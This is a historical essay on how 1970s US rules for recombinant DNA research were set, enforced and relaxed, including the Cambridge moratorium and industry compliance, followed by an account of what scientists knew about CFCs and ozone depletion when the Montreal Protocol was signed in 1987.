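Suppose that in early 1977 a biologist wanted to isolate one chicken gene by the shotgun method. The biologist first had to check the list of prohibited experiments. That list had some basis in data, because it relied partly on a government classification of microbes by the diseases they were known to cause. It did not include experiments with DNA from a healthy chicken, so this one could go ahead.

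The table then gave P3 and EK2 for birds. The committee chose these levels by judgement and did not calculate that birds needed P3 rather than P2. It reasoned that birds might carry viruses or genes that could harm people, but nobody had measured how often bird DNA makes a bacterium dangerous, or shown that it ever does.

For the host, the biologist could use chi-1776 with the plasmid pSC101. This choice rested on data, because the NIH certified a system only after its advisory committee had reviewed detailed test results. Scientists also had long experience using precautions like those in a P3 laboratory with known germs. But it was still an assumption that a recombinant organism would behave like those germs.

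Once the biologist had found the right bacterial colony, studied its DNA thoroughly and shown that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement could fall to P2 and EK1. If the biologist instead purified the gene to at least 99 per cent before putting it into the bacterium, and showed that it was free of harmful genes, the guidelines allowed a reduction of one step, to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. A laboratory can measure purity, but the committee again relied on judgement when it decided that 99 per cent purity justified a reduction of exactly one step.

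The biologist could therefore learn from tests roughly how well a barrier worked, but the committee had to decide without measurements how strong a barrier chicken DNA needed.

### Money as the means of enforcement

The biologist also needed a grant, and the NIH could enforce the rules through its funding. This made grants a choke point, a place in a supply or funding chain where a few actors can stop an activity. Applicants had to estimate the hazards and state the level of containment. A biohazard committee at their institution had to certify that the equipment, procedures and training were in place.

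The scientists who reviewed the application for the NIH then judged the containment level for themselves. Under procedures that NIH staff proposed in June 1976, they could reject a project whose precautions were irresponsibly weak, and a new NIH office had to approve every award that involved recombinant DNA. Biologists had to ask permission before changing their plans during a grant. Those who already had grants would have to stop any part of their work that did not comply.

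This gave the guidelines much more force than the moratorium had. The NIH could enforce them without a new law or a police force because it already read these applications and could withhold the money. But it mostly checked what applicants promised on paper. According to Singer, the scientist in charge of each project was mainly responsible for following the rules and also had to report accidents and serious illnesses. NIH staff planned to inspect P4 laboratories but expected to visit others only when it seemed necessary.

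The agency could not enforce the guidelines on people it did not fund. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the guidelines to their own grantees. Private companies did not need federal grants, so the rules did not bind them. Singer expected most companies to comply voluntarily while officials looked for a way to extend the rules to them.

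## Were the recombinant DNA rules justified, and whom did they serve?

The NIH wrote its guidelines assuming that foreign DNA might make the usual host, *E. coli* K-12, dangerous. Biologists began to test that assumption over the next three years.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the strain. Their papers filled an issue of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* under the title *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, reported to the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. To spread from person to person, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, settle in the intestine, compete with the bacteria already there and reach the next host. K-12 had become bad at this during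 decades in the laboratory, and a fragment of foreign DNA was very unlikely to restore everything it had lost.

This was good evidence that K-12 itself would not cause an epidemic. It was weaker evidence against the worries that K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to hardier gut bacteria before it died, or might harm the person who swallowed it even if it spread no further.

### Tests with virus DNA

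Biologists could also test Robert Pollack's 1971 fear that bacteria carrying a virus's DNA might infect somebody with the virus. The first results came from a plant virus. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) found that the bacteria copied the virus's DNA faithfully, but that the plasmid carrying it did not infect test plants.

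In 1979, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH published a more demanding experiment using polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in hamsters. They inserted the complete DNA of the virus into a plasmid and put the plasmid into K-12. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others, and found no signs of polyoma infection. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA did when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid. The viral genes were therefore intact, and their attachment to the plasmid had made them harmless.

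The results were less reassuring for phages that the team built to carry two copies of the viral DNA end to end. A mouse cell can recombine the two copies into one complete virus genome, and some mice injected with this material became infected, though it was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

Some people thought the tests had not shown enough. In December 1979, a member of the NIH's advisory committee from Harvard Medical School argued that the polyoma results, if anything, suggested a hazard. He also pointed out that weakened strains had survived in human volunteers better than their designers predicted, and that nobody had checked whether they passed DNA to anaerobes, the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. He was right that these questions were open. But the polyoma risk should be compared with that of the ordinary virus, which researchers were already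 handling, and putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it less dangerous. Tests of one virus in mice could not settle the matter for all DNA, though polyoma was a reasonable choice for a bad case.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH made its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 version adopted recommendations from a meeting of American and European scientists at Ascot, England, and shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. This shift reversed the position of the 1974 letter.

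*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the NIH handed more of the administration of the rules to others, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment. In September 1979 its committee voted for a broad exemption for work with K-12. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the committee's original work was winding down by 1982. Laboratory research had proved generally safe, and people were paying more attention to products such as insulin and to the deliberate release of modified organisms.

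There was certainly pressure to relax the rules, but evidence also seems to have changed some minds. *Scientific slop*, an article about AI-generated material in genetics, claims that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted". The Harvard member complained of an organised letter-writing campaign for the exemptions, said that the committee was treating hearsay as fact, and feared that each exemption would encourage demands for the next. But some of the people who changed their minds knew the subject very well. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who developed the weakened strain chi-1776, had supported the moratorium but came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless.

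The safety record after the rules were relaxed is better evidence than anyone's motives. If the committee had given in to pressure and ignored a real danger, the many more experiments that followed under much weaker rules should have revealed it. In a 2004 passage that Grace quotes, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

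### Does a safe record make the rules a mistake?

In 1979 James Watson wrote of the diseases that recombinant DNA might create, "I would not spend a penny trying to see if they exist." Another writer whom Grace quotes likens his position to saying that nobody knows a jungle is dangerous until a tiger eats somebody. On this view, research should continue until it meets serious harm.

A quarter of a century after Asilomar, Berg had come to agree with Watson that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks. But he added that they had no data at the time and that "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". The two men still disagreed about whether to judge a decision by what happened, as Watson did, or by what the people making it could have known, as Berg did.

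Berg's argument is stronger. Buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Watson's rule works when the first harm is small and people can undo it, but an organism that spreads by itself might cause harm they cannot undo. Watson could reply that almost any new technology might cause a disaster, so the mere possibility cannot be a reason to stop. This is a fair objection to precaution in general, but a weaker one to the 1974 letter, which asked for a short delay to a few kinds of experiments and gave a specific reason for each.

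It is harder to say whether the scientists of 1975 should have known better. Some arguments for safety were already available. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned that a newly made organism would be at a disadvantage competing with natural ones, and biologists knew from long experience that mutant bacteria tend to be weak. Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues now think they should have known better, because microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, but Grace points out that nobody knew this at the time of the conference. She finds no strong argument for safety that the scientists clearly ought to have seen, and tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern was worth acting on.

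The safe record also has limits as evidence. Biologists worked under containment in the first few years, which may partly explain why no harm occurred. That explanation became much less plausible once most experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. But the record mostly concerns accidents with ordinary laboratory organisms. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace about researchers who added a gene to mousepox virus expecting to make it less harmful, but made it more harmful. And after the Soviet Union collapsed, people learned that it had used recombinant DNA methods in its weapons programme.

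### Would the rules have worked if the danger had been real?

Grace concludes that Asilomar probably did not avert the dangers it was meant to, because they were almost non-existent. The scientists did achieve their immediate aims. They held the moratorium, agreed on recommendations, and got safer hosts and a working set of rules. She then asks how much protection they would have had if they had been right to worry.

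The weakened hosts were not as weak as they seemed, so they would have given less protection than expected. A strain that cannot make a nutrient it needs should starve outside the laboratory. But ordinary *E. coli* in sewers and human guts make that nutrient and release it when they break open. Church and his colleagues mixed disabled strains with broken wild *E. coli*, and the disabled strains survived. The NIH had certified its EK2 hosts largely on laboratory tests, which could easily miss a food source that exists only outside the laboratory.

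Even a barrier that works as intended may not be enough. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. The Asilomar approach of matching precautions to risk therefore protects well against moderate hazards that recur, but very little against a hazard that could cause catastrophe by escaping once. Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field if the work had looked somewhat more dangerous but there was no strong evidence that it was.

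Better laboratory safety was a benefit whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and Church both told Grace that it was among the most important results. The rules forced the biochemists who had moved into the field to learn how to handle microbes.

### Delays and a breach

These benefits have to be weighed against the research that the rules held up, some of which was commercial. A report on industry accompanying Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes a company that hoped to work with mammalian DNA and with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce many antibiotics, but could not do these experiments under the guidelines. Human insulin from recombinant bacteria still entered clinical trials in 1980, only five years after Asilomar. The trials might have started earlier without the rules, but the rules clearly did not stop the field from producing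 something useful.

The best-known breach also concerned insulin. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene using the plasmid pBR322, which the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the clones when they realised their mistake, and they repeated the work with a certified plasmid. Most people heard about the breach only that autumn, when *Science* reported it. There is no sign that anyone was in danger, and the NIH certified pBR322 a few months after the experiment. But the breach happened at a leading laboratory, in a race to clone a commercially valuable gene, and no inspector found it. The system depended on scientists reporting their own breaches, which those with the most to gain from a short cut had the most reason to hide.

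### The Cambridge moratorium

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily took the decision about recombinant DNA research away from scientists. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and several of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, learned of the dispute from a local newspaper. As Scheffler recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Vellucci had made a career of fighting Harvard, but he also represented people who lived close to factories and had reason to worry about industrial hazards. He asked why scientists should do this research in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Vellucci turned what scientists had treated as a matter of national research policy into one of local public health, over which cities already had broad powers.

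The council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work, later extended to six months, and set up a review board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor, leaders of neighbourhood organisations and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist who later wrote a history of the controversy. The board described itself as a kind of citizens' court and held that the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". No evidence could have met that standard in early 1977, but the board recommended that the work go ahead, with the NIH guidelines as a minimum, some extra restrictions and health checks for researchers. The council wrote these recommendations into law, banned P4 research from the city and created a committee to oversee the universities' own biohazard committees.

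So when non-scientists examined the question for themselves, they reached nearly the same answer as the scientists. This suggests that the NIH's rules for laboratories were not grossly self-serving. It also undermines the argument that the public could not have helped write them.

The Cambridge law also hindered some researchers. David Baltimore complained to the provost of MIT that it forbade research he could have done under the NIH's rules, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delays and took some of his gene cloning to Porton Down, a British laboratory for biological warfare research. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was not very sympathetic. He thought that if biologists had no organism safe enough for an experiment, they had a reason to create one.

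### Why did companies follow rules that did not bind them?

Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee, and Berg thought companies complied better than almost any university. Many people had expected companies to ignore the NIH's guidelines.

He explained that a company's laboratories and factories stand among people's homes, and that neighbours who heard it was ignoring safety rules might picket it and get it closed. For a firm with money to spend, a very secure building was cheaper than a shutdown. The report that accompanies Fornell's letter also found that industrial researchers welcomed the safety side of the guidelines.

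Scheffler adds that investors cared about certainty. Biogen, which Gilbert helped found, looked for an American site in 1980. One investor warned it against Cambridge because of the local rules, but its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. One of its executives also observed that Cambridge had already had its fight over recombinant DNA, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do. Biogen helped the city revise its law and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But it insisted on getting permission once rather than every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might otherwise close.

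In late 1980 the Genetics Institute, another new company, planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city refused the company a permit, and it gave up the site. It then opened a laboratory in Boston, despite opposition there, before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

The evidence can support the claim that companies mostly complied, but probably not the claim that all of them did. Baltimore and Berg had helped to create the system, and neither describes a check that would have caught a company breaking the rules. The Harvard member of the NIH committee said in 1979 that the agency's own records showed an overt violation by one company. The California firm Cetus stayed in Emeryville after the town passed rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them. In June 1982, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons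 of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The bacteria were apparently harmless, but Biogen's president took water samples from the sewers.

### Congress and the charge of self-interest

In 1977 members of Congress proposed to extend the NIH's rules to private industry by law. The hearings went well beyond laboratory safety, and one session in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) dealt with the place of ethics in science policy. Many of the scientists who had warned of the risks now worked against the bills. Maxine Singer, who thought legislation would be inflexible, had written in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". By October 1977 one of the people who had called for the 1974 pause was telling lawmakers that the evidence no longer supported his concern and that a law would hinder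 research. Curtiss objected to how the bills defined recombinant DNA.

No bill passed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* partly credits the NIH guidelines, which already seemed to work. Berg thought people lost interest in restricting the research when they saw that it might lead to commercial products.

Critics see this as part of a pattern that began at Asilomar. Krimsky argued that the participants assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and left out commercial uses and misuse. They came from few fields, with few people from the health sciences and none from environmental groups. He wrote that the organisers could have invited a wider range of people, but that doing so "posed the risk of losing control of the issues". The historian Susan Wright makes a similar complaint about Falmouth. The participants disagreed about several possible hazards, but the message that reached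 Congress was their agreement that K-12 could not cause an epidemic. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how democracies govern science, have criticised the use of Asilomar as a model. They argue that scientists decided which questions counted as risks before anyone else had a say, and that admirers of the meeting assume science should lead and the law should follow.

Some of the scientists' remarks support the critics. Herbert Boyer disliked the whole process and thought the attempt to avoid government regulation looked self-serving. Berg was struck by how often his colleagues saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack said that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work, and he admitted that he was free to worry about Berg's experiment because he did not need the method himself.

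The scientists' wish to avoid legislation does not show that they invented or hid the facts about K-12. They also had better evidence in 1977 than in 1974. The criticism is stronger on the subjects they left out. No one could use better data on gut bacteria to decide who should own the technology, whether to use it on human beings, or how to keep it out of weapons.

Defenders of self-regulation usually point to its flexibility. *Pathogen Security* argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early, and that guidelines are easy to update when scientific judgements change. The NIH had revised its rules nearly 30 times by 2010, and Congress would hardly have amended a statute that often. Berg also believed that scientists had earned the public's trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work, though they had good reason to want to be left alone.

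Outside regulation seems to have done less harm in Massachusetts than the scientists feared, which weakens one part of this defence. The Boston area became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and by 2024 about ninety communities there had their own rules on recombinant DNA. Local laws are not the same as a federal one, and the universities were also a strong draw for companies. Still, Scheffler's evidence shows that an industry can succeed under binding rules, and that companies sometimes prefer such rules to uncertainty.

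Around 2000, Berg doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar. In a passage reprinted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, he explained that the scientists in 1975 had acted before a permanent opposition formed, whereas newer disputes involved economic interests and deep ethical and religious differences. He thought a conference on such questions would end in "acrimony and policy stagnation".

About 300 people held a similar meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed biological weapons, which the first organisers had left to the new treaty against them. That treaty took effect in March 1975, a month after the original conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The programme also covered synthetic cells, artificial intelligence, organisms meant for release outside the laboratory, and what people want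 biotechnology to be for. With such a broad agenda, the participants issued separate appeals and did not try to agree on one set of rules.

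## How much was known about CFCs and ozone when the Montreal Protocol was signed?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, atmospheric scientists trusted the theory that CFCs could deplete ozone much more than they trusted their measurements of the ozone layer. They had spent thirteen years testing the theory, since Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in June 1974. By then CFCs had been on sale for decades and chemists could already find them throughout the lower atmosphere, whereas most of the organisms that worried the biologists at Asilomar did not exist yet.

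### The hypothesis, link by link

Daniel Albritton of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) broke the hypothesis into five links in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk he gave some months after the signing.

1. Industry releases far more chlorine compounds of this kind than nature does.
2. CFCs reach the stratosphere intact, and only there does ultraviolet radiation break them apart and free their chlorine.
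3. The chlorine destroys ozone over and over again.
4. The ozone layer gets thinner and lets more ultraviolet radiation through to the ground.
5. The extra radiation harms people and other living things.

The third link depends on two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom to form another molecule of ordinary oxygen. This frees the chlorine atom, which can then react with another ozone molecule. According to Albritton, one chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before some other process removes it from the stratosphere.

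Chlorine from CFCs can take a hydrogen atom from methane and become hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of oxygen and hydrogen, can then release the chlorine again. The damage from a given amount of chlorine therefore depends on how fast many other reactions run, and in 1974 chemists knew some of those speeds poorly.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If factories kept releasing them at the same rate, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Because the gases take years to rise into the stratosphere, any ozone loss that people noticed would probably get worse for some time, even after emissions were cut. Molina and Rowland considered only reactions between gases. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles, and such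 reactions turned out to be important over Antarctica.

### Which links had scientists tested?

By 1987 the first three links were well supported. The amount of CFCs in the air had roughly matched the total ever manufactured, so the gases were accumulating and nothing was removing them quickly. Balloon samples showed that CFCs become scarcer with height in the stratosphere, as expected if radiation breaks them up there, and instruments had detected chlorine monoxide. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation.

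The fourth link had the weakest evidence. Scientists disagreed about whether the ozone layer had thinned at all, and they had not found any increase in ultraviolet radiation at the ground. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, says in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the few available measurements showed a decrease. Those measurements did not rule out an effect from ozone loss, because clouds, haze and the height of the sun also affect how much radiation reaches the ground and can easily hide a small change. In *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* (2006), the French atmospheric scientist Gérard Mégie still found no observational proof of an increase in ultraviolet radiation outside the polar regions, long after the loss of ozone had been accepted.

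For the fifth link, researchers had experiments and medical statistics on ultraviolet radiation and skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave a rule of thumb that each 1 per cent loss of ozone raises ultraviolet radiation by about 2 per cent. It also cited a 1982 Academy estimate that each 1 per cent loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave negotiators similar estimates, which Albritton admitted were hard to test.

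### Four forecasts in eight years

Forecasts of the eventual loss changed a great deal. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy, published these estimates:

| Year | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

The estimate rose in 1979 largely because chemists had found that nitric oxide reacts much faster than they had thought with a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, producing hydroxyl. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and the chlorine then destroys ozone again. The Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston devoted a section of a report on the chemistry of the stratosphere to the revised speed. The estimate fell in 1982 mostly because of new measurements of reactions that remove hydroxyl, and further revisions lowered it again in 1984.

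Researchers were also starting to include other gases in their models. Methane ties up chlorine as hydrogen chloride, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which tends to increase ozone. Both gases were increasing and partly offset the effect of CFCs.

The 1979 panel was fairly confident in its estimate, giving a three in four chance that ozone loss would be between 9 and 24 per cent if emissions continued at the 1977 level. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that a British government study published at almost the same time concluded that such estimates meant little. The British scientists did the same calculation and also got 16.5 per cent, but they argued that the models disagreed with too many measurements and that nobody could put a number on the uncertainty. Harold Schiff, who chaired the American panel, replied that they had older data and dwelt on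 the models' few failures. The British were right to be more cautious, since within five years the Council's own estimate had fallen well below the bottom of the 1979 range.

All four forecasts predicted a loss, but laboratory work had reduced its predicted size by about three-quarters since 1979, which someone could cite as a reason to wait. The forecasts also assumed that emissions would stay constant, and by the mid-1980s emissions were growing again.

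### What scientists told the negotiators

CFC emissions rose quickly until 1974, then levelled off when the United States stopped using the chemicals in most spray cans. Albritton says the problem seemed likely for a while to go away without further action. Around 1983 emissions started to grow again, by several per cent a year, and this was one of the main reasons governments became interested in controls again.

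The scientific advice relied mainly on an assessment that the World Meteorological Organization and NASA published in 1986. Between 150 and 200 scientists from several countries had contributed, so no government could easily dismiss it as another country's science. Advisers worked out what would happen to ozone if CFC emissions kept growing, grew half as fast or stayed at their current level. Albritton gives these predictions for column ozone, the total amount of ozone above a point on the ground:

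| Emissions | Place | Predicted loss of column ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Growing by 3 per cent a year | Global average | About 10 per cent in less than 75 years |
| Frozen | Global average | No more than about 2 per cent in 75 years |
| Frozen | Equator | Less than 1 per cent in 75 years |
| Frozen | 40° north (about the latitude of Madrid) | 4 per cent in 75 years |
| Frozen | 60° north (about the latitude of Oslo) | Up to 7 per cent in 75 years |

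He does not break down the growth scenario by latitude. The figures for the frozen scenario are also not entirely consistent, since losses of 4 and 7 per cent in the north would normally raise the global average above 2 per cent. They may come from different models. Models that could calculate losses by latitude were still fairly new, and Albritton expected better results from them by 1989.

A freeze looked sufficient judged by the global average alone, but the figures by latitude showed why it might not be. A loss of 7 per cent is well outside the natural variation of column ozone at 60° north, and many of the negotiating countries were in the north. Albritton calls this perhaps the most telling information that scientists gave the negotiators.

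The models also predicted changes in the distribution of ozone by height. Even under a freeze, they predicted a loss of up to 25 per cent in the upper stratosphere, where natural variation is only about 3 per cent. That region would cool by about 5°C, which might alter air circulation. Ozone below 30 kilometres would increase by about 10 per cent and warm the ground, because ozone acts as a greenhouse gas there. The scientists advised that governments would have to cut emissions substantially to keep all these changes within acceptable limits.

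Because CFCs last so long, an early, modest cut would do more in the long run than a drastic cut later. Mégie estimates that CFCs began destroying ozone about ten years after production, on average, and that the ozone losses scientists saw in the mid-1980s reflected less than a quarter of the CFCs released by then. By the time measurements gave clear proof of the damage, several times as much would already have been unavoidable.

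### Had ozone already started to fall?

Three sets of measurements suggested that it had, and each had a problem.

| Measurements | Reported change | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Column ozone, from a network of ground instruments called Dobson spectrophotometers | Steady in the 1970s, then down about 4 per cent in the 1980s | Six or seven years are too short to establish a trend |
| Ozone at different heights, from Dobson instruments used in another way (the Umkehr method) | Down about 7.5 per cent above 30 kilometres, mostly after 1980 | Dust from volcanoes, such as El Chichón in 1982, distorts the readings |
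| Ozone at different heights, from a NASA satellite launched in 1978 | Down about 13 per cent above 30 kilometres at high latitudes | The sensor drifts as it ages |

One group of scientists at Montreal emphasised that ozone seemed to be falling at about the heights and latitudes expected from the theory, though the satellite measurements showed an even larger fall than predicted. Another group gave most weight to the ordinary Dobson readings of column ozone and did not think they showed a clear trend yet.

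The satellite record showed the largest reported decline in ozone, but it was also the record scientists had most reason to doubt. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on the data at NASA, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that contamination damaged both of the satellite's ultraviolet instruments within a year of launch. An international panel decided that the instruments could not be trusted to detect changes as small as the models predicted.

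A loss of a few per cent would have been hard to detect even with a perfect instrument. Column ozone varies from day to day and over the solar cycle, and *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) shows how much it also varies by season and latitude. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. He adds that the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The absence of a clear decline was therefore weak evidence against the theory.

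According to Albritton, in September 1987 the observations were "not considered entirely believable", but the theory justified strong predictions. Benedick calls the science speculative. That is a fair description of the forecasts of how much ozone would be lost, which had been unstable, but it is too strong for the chemistry, which had held up in thirteen years of tests.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

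In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that column ozone at Halley, a British station in Antarctica, had dropped in the southern spring to about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. The theory had not predicted this. In October 1983 it fell below 200 Dobson units for the first time. (At ground-level pressure, 200 Dobson units of pure ozone would form a layer 2 millimetres thick.) The ozone recovered towards the end of each spring.

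Before this, Bhartia and McPeters write, scientists expected global column ozone to fall by only about 1 per cent per decade. They thought the first signs would appear about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. In August 1985 Bhartia showed a conference in Prague a satellite map of ozone loss over an area the size of a continent. Rowland passed the picture to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November.

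Farman's group blamed chlorine and pointed out that Antarctic ozone had fallen as CFCs accumulated. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) describes two other explanations that were still credible at the time. One was that air from the lower atmosphere, which contains little ozone, was rising over Antarctica and pushing the ozone-rich air aside. The other was that the loss was related to the solar cycle. Farman doubted the first explanation, later recalling that his group's wind and temperature records showed no shift during the years of the decline. This was a sensible reply, but one station's weather records could not rule out a change in circulation over a whole continent.

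The chlorine explanation also had a problem, because the known reactions between gases were much too slow at those heights. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues, including Rowland, proposed an explanation. In the polar winter a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and another harmless chlorine compound react on the surface of the cloud particles and turn into forms that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns in spring, it releases the chlorine all at once. The ozone recovers after the winds break down and fresh air flows in. This was still a hypothesis in 1986, but it explained why the ozone loss occurred over Antarctica and in spring, and it relied on the kind of reaction that Molina and Rowland had left out in 1974.

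### Did NASA's computers throw the evidence away?

According to a popular story, NASA's satellite had recorded the hole for years, but its computers automatically discarded the low readings as errors. Benedick told this story to the US Senate in 2005. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, also includes a version and asks students what lesson the NASA scientists might have learned.

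Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the data, denied the story that software had deleted the low ozone readings in a letter in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He traced the story to a colleague who had answered a question wrongly on television. The software only flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possible errors, because nobody had ever reliably measured so little ozone. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden jump in flags.

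The team then checked the satellite against the only ground station whose figures it had, at the South Pole. That station was reporting about 300 units, a normal value, but the figure was wrong because the operators had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths. Halley's figures would have confirmed the satellite's, but the British did not send them to the international archive. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether a satellite could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not handle the satellite data, and NASA had not processed that month's data anyway.

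McPeters was defending his own team, and Schmidt also works for NASA. Farman was less kind, saying in an interview that the computers were flagging something like 70 per cent of the October data and nobody was looking. But the team submitted a summary of its findings, which Schmidt has published, to the Prague conference in December 1984, five months before Farman's paper came out. Even Farman thought that NASA knew by about January 1985. The popular story is therefore wrong on its main point, because NASA's scientists saw the low readings before they heard of Farman's results. A faulty check and poor communication delayed them.

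### Did the hole drive the treaty?

By the time governments were negotiating seriously, everyone involved had heard of the ozone hole. Albritton says that nobody put it forward as a reason for the Protocol, because scientists had not agreed on the cause. Nobody cited a new study of the long-term ozone records either, because it was still in progress. Benedick agrees, recalling that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might be natural. Leaving it out was also prudent, because if the treaty had relied on the hole and the cause had turned out to be the wind, opponents could have said that the case for controls had collapsed.

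The political scientist Karen Litfin, who wrote a book on the negotiations, argues that the hole shaped the outcome anyway, by creating a sense of crisis that made governments more willing to accept precautionary controls, even if nobody cited the hole as proof. Schmidt seems to assume something similar when he writes that other scientists would soon have found the hole, with much the same effect on the talks. Bhartia and McPeters take a middle position, saying that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing but greatly helped the public and politicians to accept the phase-out.

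The timing supports Litfin's view. In March 1985 governments failed to agree on any limits for CFCs. Thirty months later they agreed to cut CFCs by half, although the Academy's latest forecast of ozone loss was the lowest it had ever published. By then emissions had also started growing again, the international assessment had been published, and some producers' commercial interests had changed. But pictures of a hole over a whole continent very probably made some difference to the ministers who had to approve the treaty.

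The treaty's terms support Albritton and Benedick's account. A 50 per cent cut was a reasonable response to the losses that models predicted for high northern latitudes, but closing the hole would have required much deeper cuts. Mégie calculates that governments would have had to cut emissions by about 80 per cent just to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, and studies after the signing indicated that the hole would be permanent if chlorine stayed at its existing level. The hole probably helped persuade governments to act, but the forecasts determined the size of the cut.

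### What scientists confirmed after the signing

While delegates in Montreal were settling the last compromises, an expedition was measuring the air over Antarctica with balloons, satellites, a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane that could fly into the stratosphere. The measurements could test the rival explanations for the ozone loss directly. If ozone-poor air was simply rising from below, its chlorine would still be in intact CFCs. If CFCs were breaking down and destroying the ozone, the aircraft should find large amounts of chlorine in reactive forms.

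About two weeks after governments signed the Protocol, the researchers announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. Schmidt regards the expedition's findings as the definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation, including the reactions on cloud particles that Solomon's group had proposed.

The dispute about the rest of the world lasted until March 1988, when NASA and NOAA released the report of the Ozone Trends Panel. The panel had reviewed all the earlier measurements from the air and the ground, and added those from the expedition. It concluded that ozone had decreased by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Benedick writes that the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", along with halons,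 related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

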